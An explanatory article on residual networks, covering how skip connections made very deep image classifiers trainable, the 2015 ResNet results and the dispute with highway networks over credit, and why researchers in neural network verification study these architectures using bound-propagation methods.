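# Residual networks: how skip connections work and why verification research studies them

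## What a deep network computes and what it means to verify one

A residual network is a deep neural network made of blocks that add their input to their output, so the layers inside a block only need to compute a correction to that input. The link that carries the input past those layers is called a skip connection. The design dates from 2015, and skip connections are now standard in image classifiers and in transformers, the networks behind large language models. Researchers in neural network verification, a separate field, try to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. They study residual networks because many early proof methods assumed a plain network, whose layers form a single chain, and a skip connection adds a second path around some of the layers.

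### Layers

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. In an image classifier the input list holds the brightness of every pixel and the output list holds one score per class; the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer i as

z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i)

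Here z_{i−1} is the output of the previous layer, W_i is a matrix of weights, b_i is a list of constants (the biases), and σ is an activation function that acts on each number separately. Each of these numbers, together with its activation function, is called a neuron. An engineer chooses the number and arrangement of the layers before training sets the weights and biases.

The most important activation function for verification is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). For example, a one-neuron network might compute max(0, 2x + 1), which gives 7 for x = 3 and 0 for x = −2. Without a nonlinear function between layers, depth would add nothing, because a chain of linear maps is equivalent to a single linear map. (In this field, "linear" maps may also add a constant.) With ReLUs between the layers, a large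 enough network can approximate any continuous function.

In a fully connected layer, every output has its own weight for every input. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers instead, in which one small set of weights, the kernel, slides over the input. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives an example with four inputs and a kernel of size 2. The kernel is applied to the pairs (x1, x2), (x2, x3) and (x3, x4), producing three outputs from the same two weights. On an image, the kernel covers a small square of pixels. A layer has many kernels, and the grid of outputs from each one is called a channel. A colour image enters the network with three channels, for red, green and blue, and later layers may have hundreds. A convolution is still a linear map, so a verifier can treat it as a matrix W with many zeros and many repeated entries.

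Batch normalization is another common ingredient, and it looks harder to analyse than it is. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training. For each neuron, or each channel of a convolutional layer, the method takes the mean and variance of the values over the current small batch of training examples, and rescales:

y = γ · (x − mean) / √(variance + c) + β

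The tiny constant c prevents division by zero. γ and β are learned, so training can undo the rescaling where it does harm. An image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps with this addition than without it, though researchers still dispute why it works. During training, the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch, which would make it awkward to prove theorems about. But after training, Ioffe and Szegedy freeze the mean and variance at values that represent the whole training set. The formula then becomes a fixed linear map, which a verifier can merge with the neighbouring linear layer. For example, with mean 2, variance 4, γ = 3 and β = 1, the formula reduces to y = 1.5x − 2.

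### Gradients multiplied backwards

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are on a batch of examples. The training program computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many thousands of times.

Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute the gradient. It starts at the output and works back towards the input, multiplying by each layer's derivative along the way. A weight near the input of a 50-layer network therefore receives a gradient that is a product of about 50 factors. If each factor is 0.9, the product is 0.9^50 ≈ 0.005, and the early weights receive a gradient about 200 times smaller than the late ones do. If each factor is 1.1, the product is 1.1^50 ≈ 117. Over 50 layers, the modest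 difference between 0.9 and 1.1 grows to a factor of more than 20,000, and doubling the depth squares that factor.

In a real network the factors are matrices and the sizes vary, but the product behaves in much the same way. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), exploding gradients produce updates so large that they destroy the model, and vanishing gradients produce updates so small that the weights hardly move. Changing the step size does not solve the problem. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a step large enough to train the layers near the input makes the layers near the output unstable, while a step that suits the later layers leaves the early ones doing little more than scrambling the input at random, as they did before training. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) credits work from 1994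 with describing the problem in detail.

Several partial remedies existed by early 2015. A ReLU has slope exactly 1 for positive inputs, so it passes the gradient on without shrinking it, whereas the slopes of the older S-shaped activation functions fall towards zero for large inputs. Ioffe and Szegedy list ReLUs, careful choice of the initial weights and small training steps as the usual precautions. They propose batch normalization as another, because it makes gradients less dependent on the scale of the weights.

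### The verification query

To verify a network is to prove that it meets a precisely stated requirement. In the form that Liu and colleagues use, a verification query consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the task is to determine whether f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Such a requirement is narrower than recognising cats, which nobody can prove a classifier does because nobody can define mathematically what it is for a picture to show a cat.

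The most studied example is robustness to small changes in an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly. The input set X contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The output condition is that the correct class scores higher than every other class. A proof of robustness covers only the images in X, so robustness around another image needs a separate proof. Other queries concern control systems. A well-known one requires a collision-avoidance network for aircraft to advise a right turn when an intruder approaches from the left.

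Researchers cannot settle such a query by testing every image in the set X, because there are too many. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. If each may move by at most two of its 256 brightness levels, it can take up to five values, so X contains up to 5^3072 images, a number with more than 2,100 digits. Researchers instead test robustness with attacks rather than random sampling. An attack uses the gradient again, this time to adjust the pixels instead of the weights, in the direction that raises the score of a wrong class. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), brings the image back inside X after every step. One misclassified image in X refutes the claim, but a failed attack leaves the query open because a better search might have found one.

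A verifier is a program that looks for both a proof that a property holds and a counterexample to it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the field's annual competition. Each problem has a time limit, and a run can end with a proof, a counterexample, or no answer. Verifiers often report a proof as "unsat" and a counterexample as "sat". These terms come from logic and can be confusing, because the verifier's formal task is to satisfy a description of a counterexample. "Unsat" is therefore the good outcome, since it means that no counterexample exists.

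A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer, either a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. Researchers refuse to give up soundness, and the competition's scoring reflects this, with a correct answer earning 10 points, no answer earning none, and a wrong answer losing 150. Completeness takes a lot of computation. For ReLU networks the robustness question is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems for which no one knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, noted that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could take several hours on a network of 300 neurons. Many verifiers therefore stay sound but give up completeness, and return "unknown" when their approximations are too coarse.

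Most verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but a deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that even a sound proof about the exact network does not automatically carry over to the deployed one. Rounding also complicates the checking of counterexamples. The competition's organisers rerun each claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment, but Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict on a case very close to the boundary can still depend on the numerical details of the run.

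### Bounds instead of values

A program can reason about 5^3072 images, or about the infinitely many in a continuous range, by replacing each number in the network with a range guaranteed to contain it. The simplest method is interval arithmetic. If x lies in [5, 10] and y in [20, 30], then 3x + 2y lies between 3·5 + 2·20 = 55 and 3·10 + 2·30 = 90. A negative weight swaps the ends, so 3x − 2y lies between 15 − 60 = −45 and 30 − 40 = −10. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the program applies it to both ends, and the interval [−1, 1] becomes [0, 1]. Working forward from the pixel ranges to the class scores takes little more computation than running the network twice, and the final intervals are sure to contain every score the network can produce on X.

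The intervals may also contain many values that the network never produces, because an interval does not record where a value came from. If x lies in [0, 1], then x + (−x) is always 0, but interval arithmetic adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and returns [−1, 1]. Networks repeatedly add quantities that depend on the same input (a skip connection adds one more such sum), and the excess width compounds with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports this effect in a verifier split across two processors, where the split required intervals for some intermediate layers in place of the tighter linear bounds described below. The lower bounds on the outputs shifted by up to 5.6 on one fully connected test network, and by up to 792 on a deeper one of the same width. The bounds were still correct but too loose to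 be useful. Training can compensate to some extent. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) found that interval bounds were quite weak on networks in general but tight on networks trained using those bounds.

Linear bounds keep some of the lost information, by enclosing each neuron's output between two straight lines in its input. Linear layers need no approximation at all, so everything turns on the ReLU. Let its input x lie in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU simply returns x, and if u ≤ 0 it returns 0; both cases are exactly linear. The trouble comes from an unstable ReLU, one with l < 0 < u. For it, Zhang and colleagues use the bounds

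αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the graph lies on or below it. The lower line, αx, passes through the origin. It stays on or below the graph because αx is at most x when x is positive and at most 0 when x is negative.

For the interval [−1, 1], the upper line is (x + 1)/2. It is exact at both ends and loosest at x = 0, where it gives 0.5 and the true value is 0. The lower line is αx for any α from 0 to 1. Some choices allow outputs that the interval [0, 1] rules out. For example, x/2 goes down to −0.5, although ReLU is never negative. The linear bounds help when the output is combined with other quantities that depend on x. Consider ReLU(x) − x, whose true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic subtracts [−1, 1] from [0, 1] and returns [−1, 2]. With the linear bounds, the upper side is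 (x + 1)/2 − x = (1 − x)/2, which is at most 1, and the lower side with α = 1 is x − x = 0. This gives the true range, [0, 1]. With α = 0, the lower side would be −x, which reaches −1, and the result would be the looser range [−1, 1].

CROWN, a method by Zhang and colleagues, bounds a whole network by starting with a quantity at the output, such as the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival, and substituting backwards layer by layer. For a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. This leaves a single linear function of the pixels, whose minimum over X is its value at x₀ minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. If that minimum is positive for every rival class, the network is robust at x₀. On one processor core, CROWN handled networks of over 10,000 neurons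 in about a minute. It sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the graph. Later verifiers, including *Beta-CROWN* (2021), instead tune each α by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as possible.

Such tuning has a limit. The upper line and the two extreme lower lines, 0 and x, enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex region containing the graph of a single ReLU. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds these triangles allow on networks for small images. The smallest perturbation that PGD found was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the radius they could prove safe. The proofs also fell short of the exact answers from a complete solver, so weak attacks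 cannot fully explain the gap.

Complete verifiers split a ReLU's input range at 0 and treat the two sides as separate cases, in a procedure called branch and bound. The ReLU is exactly 0 on [−1, 0] and exactly x on [0, 1], so neither case needs the triangle approximation at that neuron. Every split can double the number of cases, so 30 unstable ReLUs could require 2^30 cases, over a billion, in the worst case. In practice, the verifier computes bounds for each case as it arises and drops those that the bounds already prove, so tight bounds early on prevent a lot of splitting later.

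## 2015: the residual network and the problem it solved

By early 2015, researchers could train plain networks of twenty or thirty layers using careful starting weights and batch normalization. Both competition results and theory suggested that more layers would help. In the main yearly test, the ImageNet competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes after training on 1.28 million labelled examples. The usual score was top-5 error, the share of photographs whose true class is missing from the program's five best guesses. *Deep Residual Learning* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), the slides of the team that won in 2015, shows that the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, with a network of eight layers, and to 6.7% in 2014, when the leading networks had around 20. In theory, a deep network can represent some functions with exponentially fewer neurons than a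 shallow one.

Beyond that depth, extra layers made plain networks worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The 56-layer network made more mistakes on both the test images and the training images. A 110-layer plain network never got below 60% error. On ImageNet, a 34-layer plain network got 28.54% of the validation images wrong on its first guess (the top-1 error), against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. That gap is small, but the deeper network also had higher training error throughout training. He and colleagues call this the degradation problem.

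Overfitting, the most obvious explanation, does not explain the degradation problem, because adding layers raises the error on the training images themselves. A network that overfits has low error on those images but does badly on new ones, because it has learned accidental details of the training set.

Training error should never have to rise with depth, because a deeper network can copy a shallower one. Inserting 16 layers that pass their input on unchanged into a trained 18-layer network produces a 34-layer network that gives the same answers and so makes the same mistakes. The values leaving a ReLU are never negative, so a layer whose weight matrix is the identity and whose biases are zero passes them on unchanged, computing max(0, x) = x. Weights at least this good therefore exist for every 34-layer network of the same design, but the training program did not find them. He and colleagues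 concluded that degradation is a failure of optimization, the search for good weights, and not a lack of expressive power in the deeper network.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" argues that vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the reason deeper plain networks had higher training error. The plain networks used batch normalization, and their measured gradients were of a healthy size. Training for three times as many steps did not fix the problem either. The paper suggests that very deep plain networks might converge exponentially slowly, but leaves the explanation to later work.

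### Shortcuts before the residual network

Skip connections are much older than the degradation problem. Frank Rosenblatt described a three-layer network with skip connections in 1961, and in 1988 Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock trained a network in which every layer fed all the later ones. The 1988 shortcuts had their own randomly initialized weights, so a value changed as it passed through them.

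The shortcut without weights comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and apply the same layer at every step. On a sequence of 1,000 items, the gradient passes back through that layer 1,000 times, and it vanishes or explodes just as it would in a chain of 1,000 layers. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in a diploma thesis in 1991. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It contains a memory cell that keeps its old value and adds new content to it:

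c_t = c_{t−1} + new content

Each step along this path multiplies the gradient by exactly 1, so the gradient is unchanged even after 1,000 steps. A version from 2000 added a "forget gate" to the path, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that lets the cell clear its memory.

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, carried the gated path over from recurrent networks to ordinary layered ones. A layer of a highway network computes

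y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x))

Here H(x) is what an ordinary layer would compute, and T(x), the transform gate, is a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron. If T is 1, the layer behaves like a layer of a plain network, and if T is 0, it copies its input. The gate depends on the input: T(x) = σ(W_T x + b_T), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and W_T and b_T are learned in training. Srivastava and colleagues started the bias b_T at a negative value so that a new network would mostly copy its input. For example, if b_T is −3 and W_T x is 0, T is about 0.05, so the output is about 95% input.

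Their longer paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), compares plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each layer had about 5,000 weights in both designs, and each design got 100 runs with randomly chosen training settings. The plain networks trained very well at 10 and 20 layers and much worse at 50 and 100. At 100 layers, the highway network performed more than 100 times better than the plain one. Highway layers prevented most of the decline in performance with depth, but the experiments did not show that added depth improved performance. The highway networks with 50 and 100 layers did about as well as those with 10 and 20, and on CIFAR-10 a 19-layer network reached 92.46% accuracy while one with 32 layers and roughly half the weights reached 91.20%. The first paper also mentioned a 900-layer network that was training without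 difficulty, but the run was unfinished.

Besides preserving the gradient, the trained gates responded differently to different inputs. In a 50-layer network for CIFAR-100, a version of the same collection with 100 classes, most gates were active on average over all images, but only a few opened for any single image. Srivastava and colleagues saw this as a possible advantage over fixed shortcuts, because the network can use different layers for different inputs.

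### The residual block

He and colleagues used a shortcut with no gates at all. They let a few layers compute the difference between the desired output and the input, and then added the input back:

y = x + F(x)

The layers that compute F form the residual branch, and the link that carries x is an identity shortcut. In the simplest version, without biases or batch normalization, F(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x) and the block outputs ReLU(F(x) + x). With one neuron per layer and weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.2, an input of 2 gives F(2) = 0.2 · max(0, 1) = 0.2 and an output of 2.2. If both weights are zero, F(2) = 0 and the output is 2.

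Residual blocks are designed to make copying the input easy. For a plain layer to do this, training has to find an identity matrix, whereas a residual block copies its input when its weights are zero. He and colleagues acknowledged that an exact copy is rarely the best function for a layer to compute. They hypothesized that the best function is usually closer to a copy than to zero, so a small correction is easier to learn than the whole function. As evidence, they measured how strongly layers responded to their inputs in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The responses were generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones, and smaller again in deeper residual networks. This result is consistent with their hypothesis but does not establish that small corrections are why training succeeds.

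The residual branch needs at least two layers to be useful. With a single linear layer, the block computes W₁x + x = (W₁ + I)x, where I is the identity matrix. This is another linear layer, and He and colleagues saw no benefit from it.

A residual block is simpler to verify than a highway layer because it has no gates. A highway layer multiplies H(x) by T(x), and since both depend on the input, the product is nonlinear and needs its own approximation. The only operation a residual block adds to those in a plain ReLU network is the sum of two paths that start from the same values, and this sum is linear.

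### From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152

Networks built from these blocks are called ResNets, and the number in a network's name is its number of layers. Kaiming He and colleagues used two kinds of block. The basic block has two convolutional layers with 3×3 kernels. Batch normalization follows each convolution, and the ReLUs come after the first normalization and after the addition. A 2016 version, the pre-activation block, moves the normalizations and ReLUs in front of the convolutions. The bottleneck block has three convolutional layers, with kernels of size 1×1, 3×3 and 1×1. A 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at each pixel without using neighbouring pixels. The first one reduces the number of channels, the 3×3 layer operates on the reduced set, and the last one restores the original number so that the result can be added to the block's input.

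A bottleneck block has far fewer weights than a basic block of the same width. At 256 channels, the two 3×3 layers of a basic block have 2 · (3 · 3 · 256 · 256) = 1,179,648 weights. A bottleneck that narrows to 64 channels has 256 · 64 in the first layer, 3 · 3 · 64 · 64 in the second and 64 · 256 in the third, for a total of 69,632. This is about a seventeenth as many, and slightly fewer than the 73,728 in a basic block that works on 64 channels throughout. Kaiming He and colleagues chose the bottleneck to limit training time. Deep networks of basic blocks also gained accuracy from depth, but they required more computation.

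A ResNet for ImageNet takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels. A 7 × 7 convolution and a pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, first shrink the grid to 56 × 56. Four stages of blocks follow, on grids of 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7. Between stages, a convolution shrinks the grid by moving its kernel two pixels at a time instead of one (a stride of 2). The number of channels also doubles there, from 64 to 128, 256 and 512 in the networks with basic blocks. Each layer then has a quarter as many positions and applies four times as many weights at each, so the work per layer stays the same. After the last stage, the network averages each channel over the whole grid, and one fully connected layer turns the averages into 1,000 class scores.

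| Network | Block | Blocks in the four stages | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | basic | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.8 billion |
| ResNet-34 | basic | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 3.6 billion |
| ResNet-50 | bottleneck | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 3.8 billion |
| ResNet-101 | bottleneck | 3, 4, 23, 3 | 7.6 billion |
| ResNet-152 | bottleneck | 3, 8, 36, 3 | 11.3 billion |

The number in a ResNet's name is the number of convolutional layers on the main path plus the final fully connected layer. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks of three layers each, plus the opening convolution and the final layer. Even ResNet-152 needs less computation than VGG-16, a plain 16-layer network from 2014 that takes 15.3 billion multiply-adds because its layers have more channels.

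An identity shortcut works only where the input and output of a block have the same size, and where a new stage begins they do not. He and colleagues tried three solutions:

- In option A, the shortcut takes every second pixel in each direction and fills the additional channels with zeros, so it still has no weights.
- Option B uses a projection shortcut, a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2, where the size changes and identity shortcuts everywhere else.
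- Option C uses projection shortcuts in every block.

In a bottleneck block, the shortcut joins the two wide ends, so at 256 channels option C's projection would add 256 · 256 = 65,536 weights and nearly double the block's size. ResNet-50 and the deeper networks use option B instead.

### What the shortcuts changed

In the main ImageNet experiment, He and colleagues compared plain and residual networks with the same layers and, because the shortcuts used option A, the same number of weights. At 18 layers, the shortcuts barely changed the final top-1 error (27.94% without them, 27.88% with them), but the residual network learned faster at the start. At 34 layers, the shortcuts reduced the error from 28.54% to 25.03%. The 34-layer residual network also had a considerably lower training error than the 18-layer one, so the degradation problem was gone in this range.

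The type of shortcut mattered much less than having one. For the 34-layer network, options A, B and C gave errors of 25.03%, 24.52% and 24.19%, and He and colleagues attributed C's small advantage to its extra weights. The advantage did not last at greater depth. When He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) put 1×1 convolutions on all the shortcuts of a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, its test error rose from 6.61% to 12.22%. The training error rose too, even though a 1×1 convolution can represent the identity.

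Error kept falling as layers were added, up to 152. He and colleagues report top-1 errors of 22.85% for ResNet-50, 21.75% for ResNet-101 and 21.43% for ResNet-152. When each image was tested at several sizes, ResNet-152 alone reached a top-5 error of 4.49% on the validation images. For the competition they combined six residual networks, two of them with 152 layers, and won with 3.57% on the test images. The drop from 6.7% the year before exaggerates the effect of the shortcuts, because other teams had also made progress. Ioffe and Szegedy had already reached 4.82% by combining several networks that used batch normalization.

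The same team won four other contests that year for finding and outlining objects in images. In one comparison, they replaced VGG-16 with ResNet-101 in an existing object detection system and changed nothing else, which isolated the network's contribution. The standard score on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, rose from 21.2 to 27.2.

Kaiming He and colleagues tested deeper networks on CIFAR-10, where the images are small and training takes less computation. These networks have three stages of basic blocks with 16, 32 and 64 channels, and their shortcuts have no weights. The test error fell steadily with depth, from 8.75% at 20 layers to 7.51% at 32, 6.97% at 56 and 6.43% at 110. The last figure is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61%. The 110-layer network was slow to start learning with the normal step size, so they used a smaller one for about the first 400 steps. The network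 had 1.7 million weights, fewer than the 2.3 million of the 19-layer highway network, whose best error was 7.54%.

The largest of these networks had 1,202 layers and 19.4 million weights. It trained without difficulty and misclassified fewer than 0.1% of the training images, but its test error was 7.93%, worse than the 110-layer network's. Kaiming He and his colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the network was probably far too large for 50,000 images. In this experiment, optimization no longer limited the depth of networks with shortcuts.

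Ten years later, Liu and Goh (2025), in *ResNet*, repeated the basic comparison on CIFAR-10 with a version of ResNet-18. It reached 89.9% accuracy with shortcuts and 86.0% without them. They put more emphasis on its lead of 5.8 percentage points over a conventional network. But that network had only four convolutional blocks and 392,000 weights, compared with 11.2 million weights in the ResNet, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the shortcuts from the effect of size.

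Even the difference of 3.9 points is hard to interpret. In 2015, shortcuts hardly affected the final accuracy at 18 layers, although that was on ImageNet. Liu and Goh trained for at most 30 passes through the data, which favours whichever network learns faster. Both of their networks also fell well short of their potential, since the 20-layer ResNet of 2015 reached 91.25% with only 270,000 weights. They also report that training took 24 minutes with shortcuts and 210 without. Their stopping rule required at least eight passes, so the number of passes can explain at most a fourfold difference in time, and something else must have differed between the two runs. The experiment found an effect in the same direction as the older ones, but it is not a reliable measure of the effect's size.

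Shortcuts may also change the kind of function that a network computes. A ReLU network computes a single linear function while no ReLU switches on or off, so it divides its input space into regions and is linear on each one. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) counts these regions in networks with five hidden layers of four neurons each. The networks with skip connections had more regions throughout training and even before it began, which the researchers had not expected. A complete verifier that splits ReLUs into cases may have to examine many of these regions, so a higher count could mean more work. However, these networks had only 20 neurons each, and the result may not carry over to a ResNet with many thousands.

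### Who invented residual learning

Kaiming He and colleagues described highway networks as concurrent with their own work, although the first highway paper had appeared seven months earlier. They pointed out that a highway gate has weights and can close the shortcut, while an identity shortcut has no weights and is always open. They added that highway networks had not shown accuracy gains from extreme depth, such as more than 100 layers.

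Schmidhuber has contested this account for years. In *Who invented deep residual learning?*, Schmidhuber (2025) gives a timeline of the idea and notes that a paper on residual learning had become the most cited scientific article of the century. He published another essay in June 2026 which, according to the blogger akmaier in *Five Months in Munich*, traces residual connections with a weight of 1.0 to Hochreiter's 1991 thesis, and then through the LSTM and highway networks to the ResNet. akmaier agrees that "concurrent" undersells the highway papers, and endorses Schmidhuber's rule that inventors deserve credit for inventing a method and popularizers for popularizing it.

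The algebra partly supports both sides. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, start from a general highway layer with two separate gates, y = H(x) · T(x) + x · C(x). Fixing both gates at 1 gives y = H(x) + x, which is a residual block. But the highway networks of 2015 tied the gates together by setting C = 1 − T, so they cannot both be 1. If C is 1, T is 0 and H(x) drops out. Greff and colleagues also show that the tied formula is the same as y = x + T(x) · (H(x) − x), so every tied highway layer is a residual block with a gated residual branch.

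On this evidence, Schmidhuber's group has a strong claim to credit for the additive path and for the first layered networks that used it to train at 100 layers. Kaiming He and his colleagues popularized the path, found that it works without gates, and were the first to show that very deep networks built this way are also more accurate.

Whether removing the gates improved the network or only simplified it is still disputed. In their 2016 paper, He and colleagues put highway-style gates into the 110-layer CIFAR-10 network. The best version had a test error of 8.70%, against 6.61% for identity shortcuts. The results depended heavily on the gates' initial bias. A bias of −6 worked best, while values from 0 to −5 left the error above 20%. When they gated only the shortcut, a bias of −6, which keeps the shortcut almost fully open, brought the error down to 6.91%. They concluded that gates on the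 shortcut hinder training. In *Weighted Skip Connections are Not Harmful for Deep Nets*, the GitHub user flukeskywalker attributes that conclusion to mistakes in the experimental design and provides code for training 110-layer networks of both kinds.

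## 2016 to 2026: why identity skip connections make deep networks trainable

The 2015 experiments showed that shortcuts remove the degradation problem, but not how. Vanishing gradients, the standard explanation for why very deep networks fail, did not obviously apply, because the plain networks that failed had gradients of a healthy size. Over the next decade, researchers proposed several explanations and tested most of them by changing a network and checking whether it still trained.

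### A direct path from end to end

In their 2016 follow-up paper, He and colleagues started from a simplified network. Suppose every block computes x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l), with an identity shortcut and no ReLU after the addition. Then x_1 = x_0 + F_0(x_0), and x_2 = x_1 + F_1(x_1) = x_0 + F_0(x_0) + F_1(x_1). Repeating the substitution over L blocks gives

x_L = x_0 + F_0(x_0) + F_1(x_1) + … + F_{L−1}(x_{L−1})

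A residual network's output is the original input plus a sum of corrections, whereas a plain network's output is roughly the input multiplied by one matrix after another.

The sum can start from any block l instead of block 0. Differentiating it with the chain rule gives the gradient that reaches block l:

∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L · (1 + ∂/∂x_l [F_l(x_l) + … + F_{L−1}(x_{L−1})])

Here E is the loss, and the 1 stands for the identity matrix. Because of that 1, the gradient at the end of the network also reaches block l without passing through any weights. The second term accounts for the gradient that comes back through the residual branches. The total would vanish only if the second term equaled −1, which He and colleagues argue is unlikely for every image in a batch at once.

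This argument is plausible, but it is not a proof. In a network with one neuron per layer whose branches all compute F(x) = wx, each block multiplies the gradient by 1 + w, so 54 blocks multiply it by (1 + w)^54. This factor is about 0.003 when w = −0.1 and about 172 when w = 0.1, so the gradient can still vanish or explode despite the direct term. The shortcuts guarantee only that the gradient passes unchanged when the branches contribute nothing, whereas in a plain network it would disappear.

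If the shortcut scales its input by λ, so that each block computes λx_l + F_l(x_l), the same algebra gives a direct term of λ^L. The 110-layer network for CIFAR-10 has 54 blocks, so λ = 0.9 leaves 0.9^54, or about 0.34%, of the direct signal. With λ = 0.5, about 6 parts in 10^17 remain.

Kaiming He and colleagues tested this on the 110-layer network, which had a test error of 6.61% with identity shortcuts. Halving the shortcut values pushed the error above 20%, which they counted as a failure. Halving the branch outputs as well gave 12.35%. Dropout on the shortcuts, which sets a random half of the values to zero during training, also failed. A gate on the shortcut alone gave 12.86% when it started half open, much worse than when it started almost fully open. The closer the shortcut was to the identity, the lower the error, as the analysis predicts. But the variants mostly used training settings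 chosen for the original network, so some might have done better with settings tuned for them.

The derivation does not strictly hold at the projection shortcuts that a standard ResNet uses where the feature map shrinks. The network has only two of these on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, too few for an exponential effect.

### Moving the ReLU off the path

The 2015 block breaks one of the assumptions because it applies a ReLU after the addition, which sets any negative value on the main path to zero at the end of every block. He and colleagues designed the pre-activation block to remove this ReLU from the main path. Its branch applies normalization, ReLU and convolution, in that order, twice, and nothing follows the addition.

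"Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" compared several orders of the operations in each block, using the 110-layer network. Full pre-activation reduced the error from 6.61% to 6.37%. Moving only the ReLUs before the convolutions gave 6.71%, about the same as the original. Placing batch normalization after the addition raised the error to 8.17%, because it also rescales the shortcut's signal. Placing the last ReLU at the end of the branch, just before the addition, gave 7.84%. This order leaves the shortcut unchanged, but the branch can only output values of zero or more, so the signal can never decrease from block to block.

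These differences are small at 110 layers and large at 1,001. A 1,001-layer network of original blocks had a test error of 7.61% on CIFAR-10, and its training error fell very slowly at first. Pre-activation blocks lowered the test error to 4.92%, or 4.62% with smaller batches. On CIFAR-100, they lowered it from 27.82% to 22.71%. The 2015 paper attributed the disappointing result of its 1,202-layer network to overfitting. The later comparison suggests that the ReLUs on the main path also contributed.

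Pre-activation also improved generalization. At 164 layers, the pre-activation network finished training with a slightly higher loss than the original but made fewer mistakes on test images. Kaiming He and colleagues attribute this to regularization (any effect that reduces overfitting), because every convolution now receives normalized inputs. On ImageNet, the original 200-layer network had a higher error rate than the 152-layer one (21.8% against 21.3%) despite a lower training error. Pre-activation reduced the 200-layer network's error rate to 20.7%.

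### Many paths of different lengths

If the branches of two blocks have derivatives a and b, backpropagating through both blocks multiplies the gradient by (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab. Each term corresponds to one route through the blocks, with 1 for the route that skips both branches, a and b for the routes through one branch each, and ab for the route through both. With n blocks there are 2^n routes.

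Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed treating a residual network as this collection of paths. An ensemble is a group of networks whose answers are averaged, and removing a few members does little harm. To test the comparison, they trained a 110-layer pre-activation network on CIFAR-10 and deleted the residual branch of one block at a time, leaving its shortcut in place. The deletions made a noticeable difference only in the blocks that shrink the grid, and even there the damage was modest. Deleting any one layer of a 15-layer plain network reduced its accuracy to chance.

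Deleting ten of the 54 blocks left only about one in a thousand paths (2^44 of 2^54), but the error rose to only around 20%. Deleting 20 blocks severely reduced performance. Swapping pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually, although it created paths that the network had never used in training.

These results do not require the paths to be independent, because the output is a sum of 54 corrections and removing one small term changes it only slightly. The paths also share weights, and the forward computation cannot be separated exactly into paths, because F_1(x_0 + F_0(x_0)) is not F_1(x_0) + F_1(F_0(x_0)) when F_1 contains a ReLU. Veit and colleagues acknowledge that residual networks are not strict ensembles. In their 2016 paper on highway and residual networks, Greff and colleagues instead view successive blocks as gradually refining one estimate, which fits the deletion results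 equally well.

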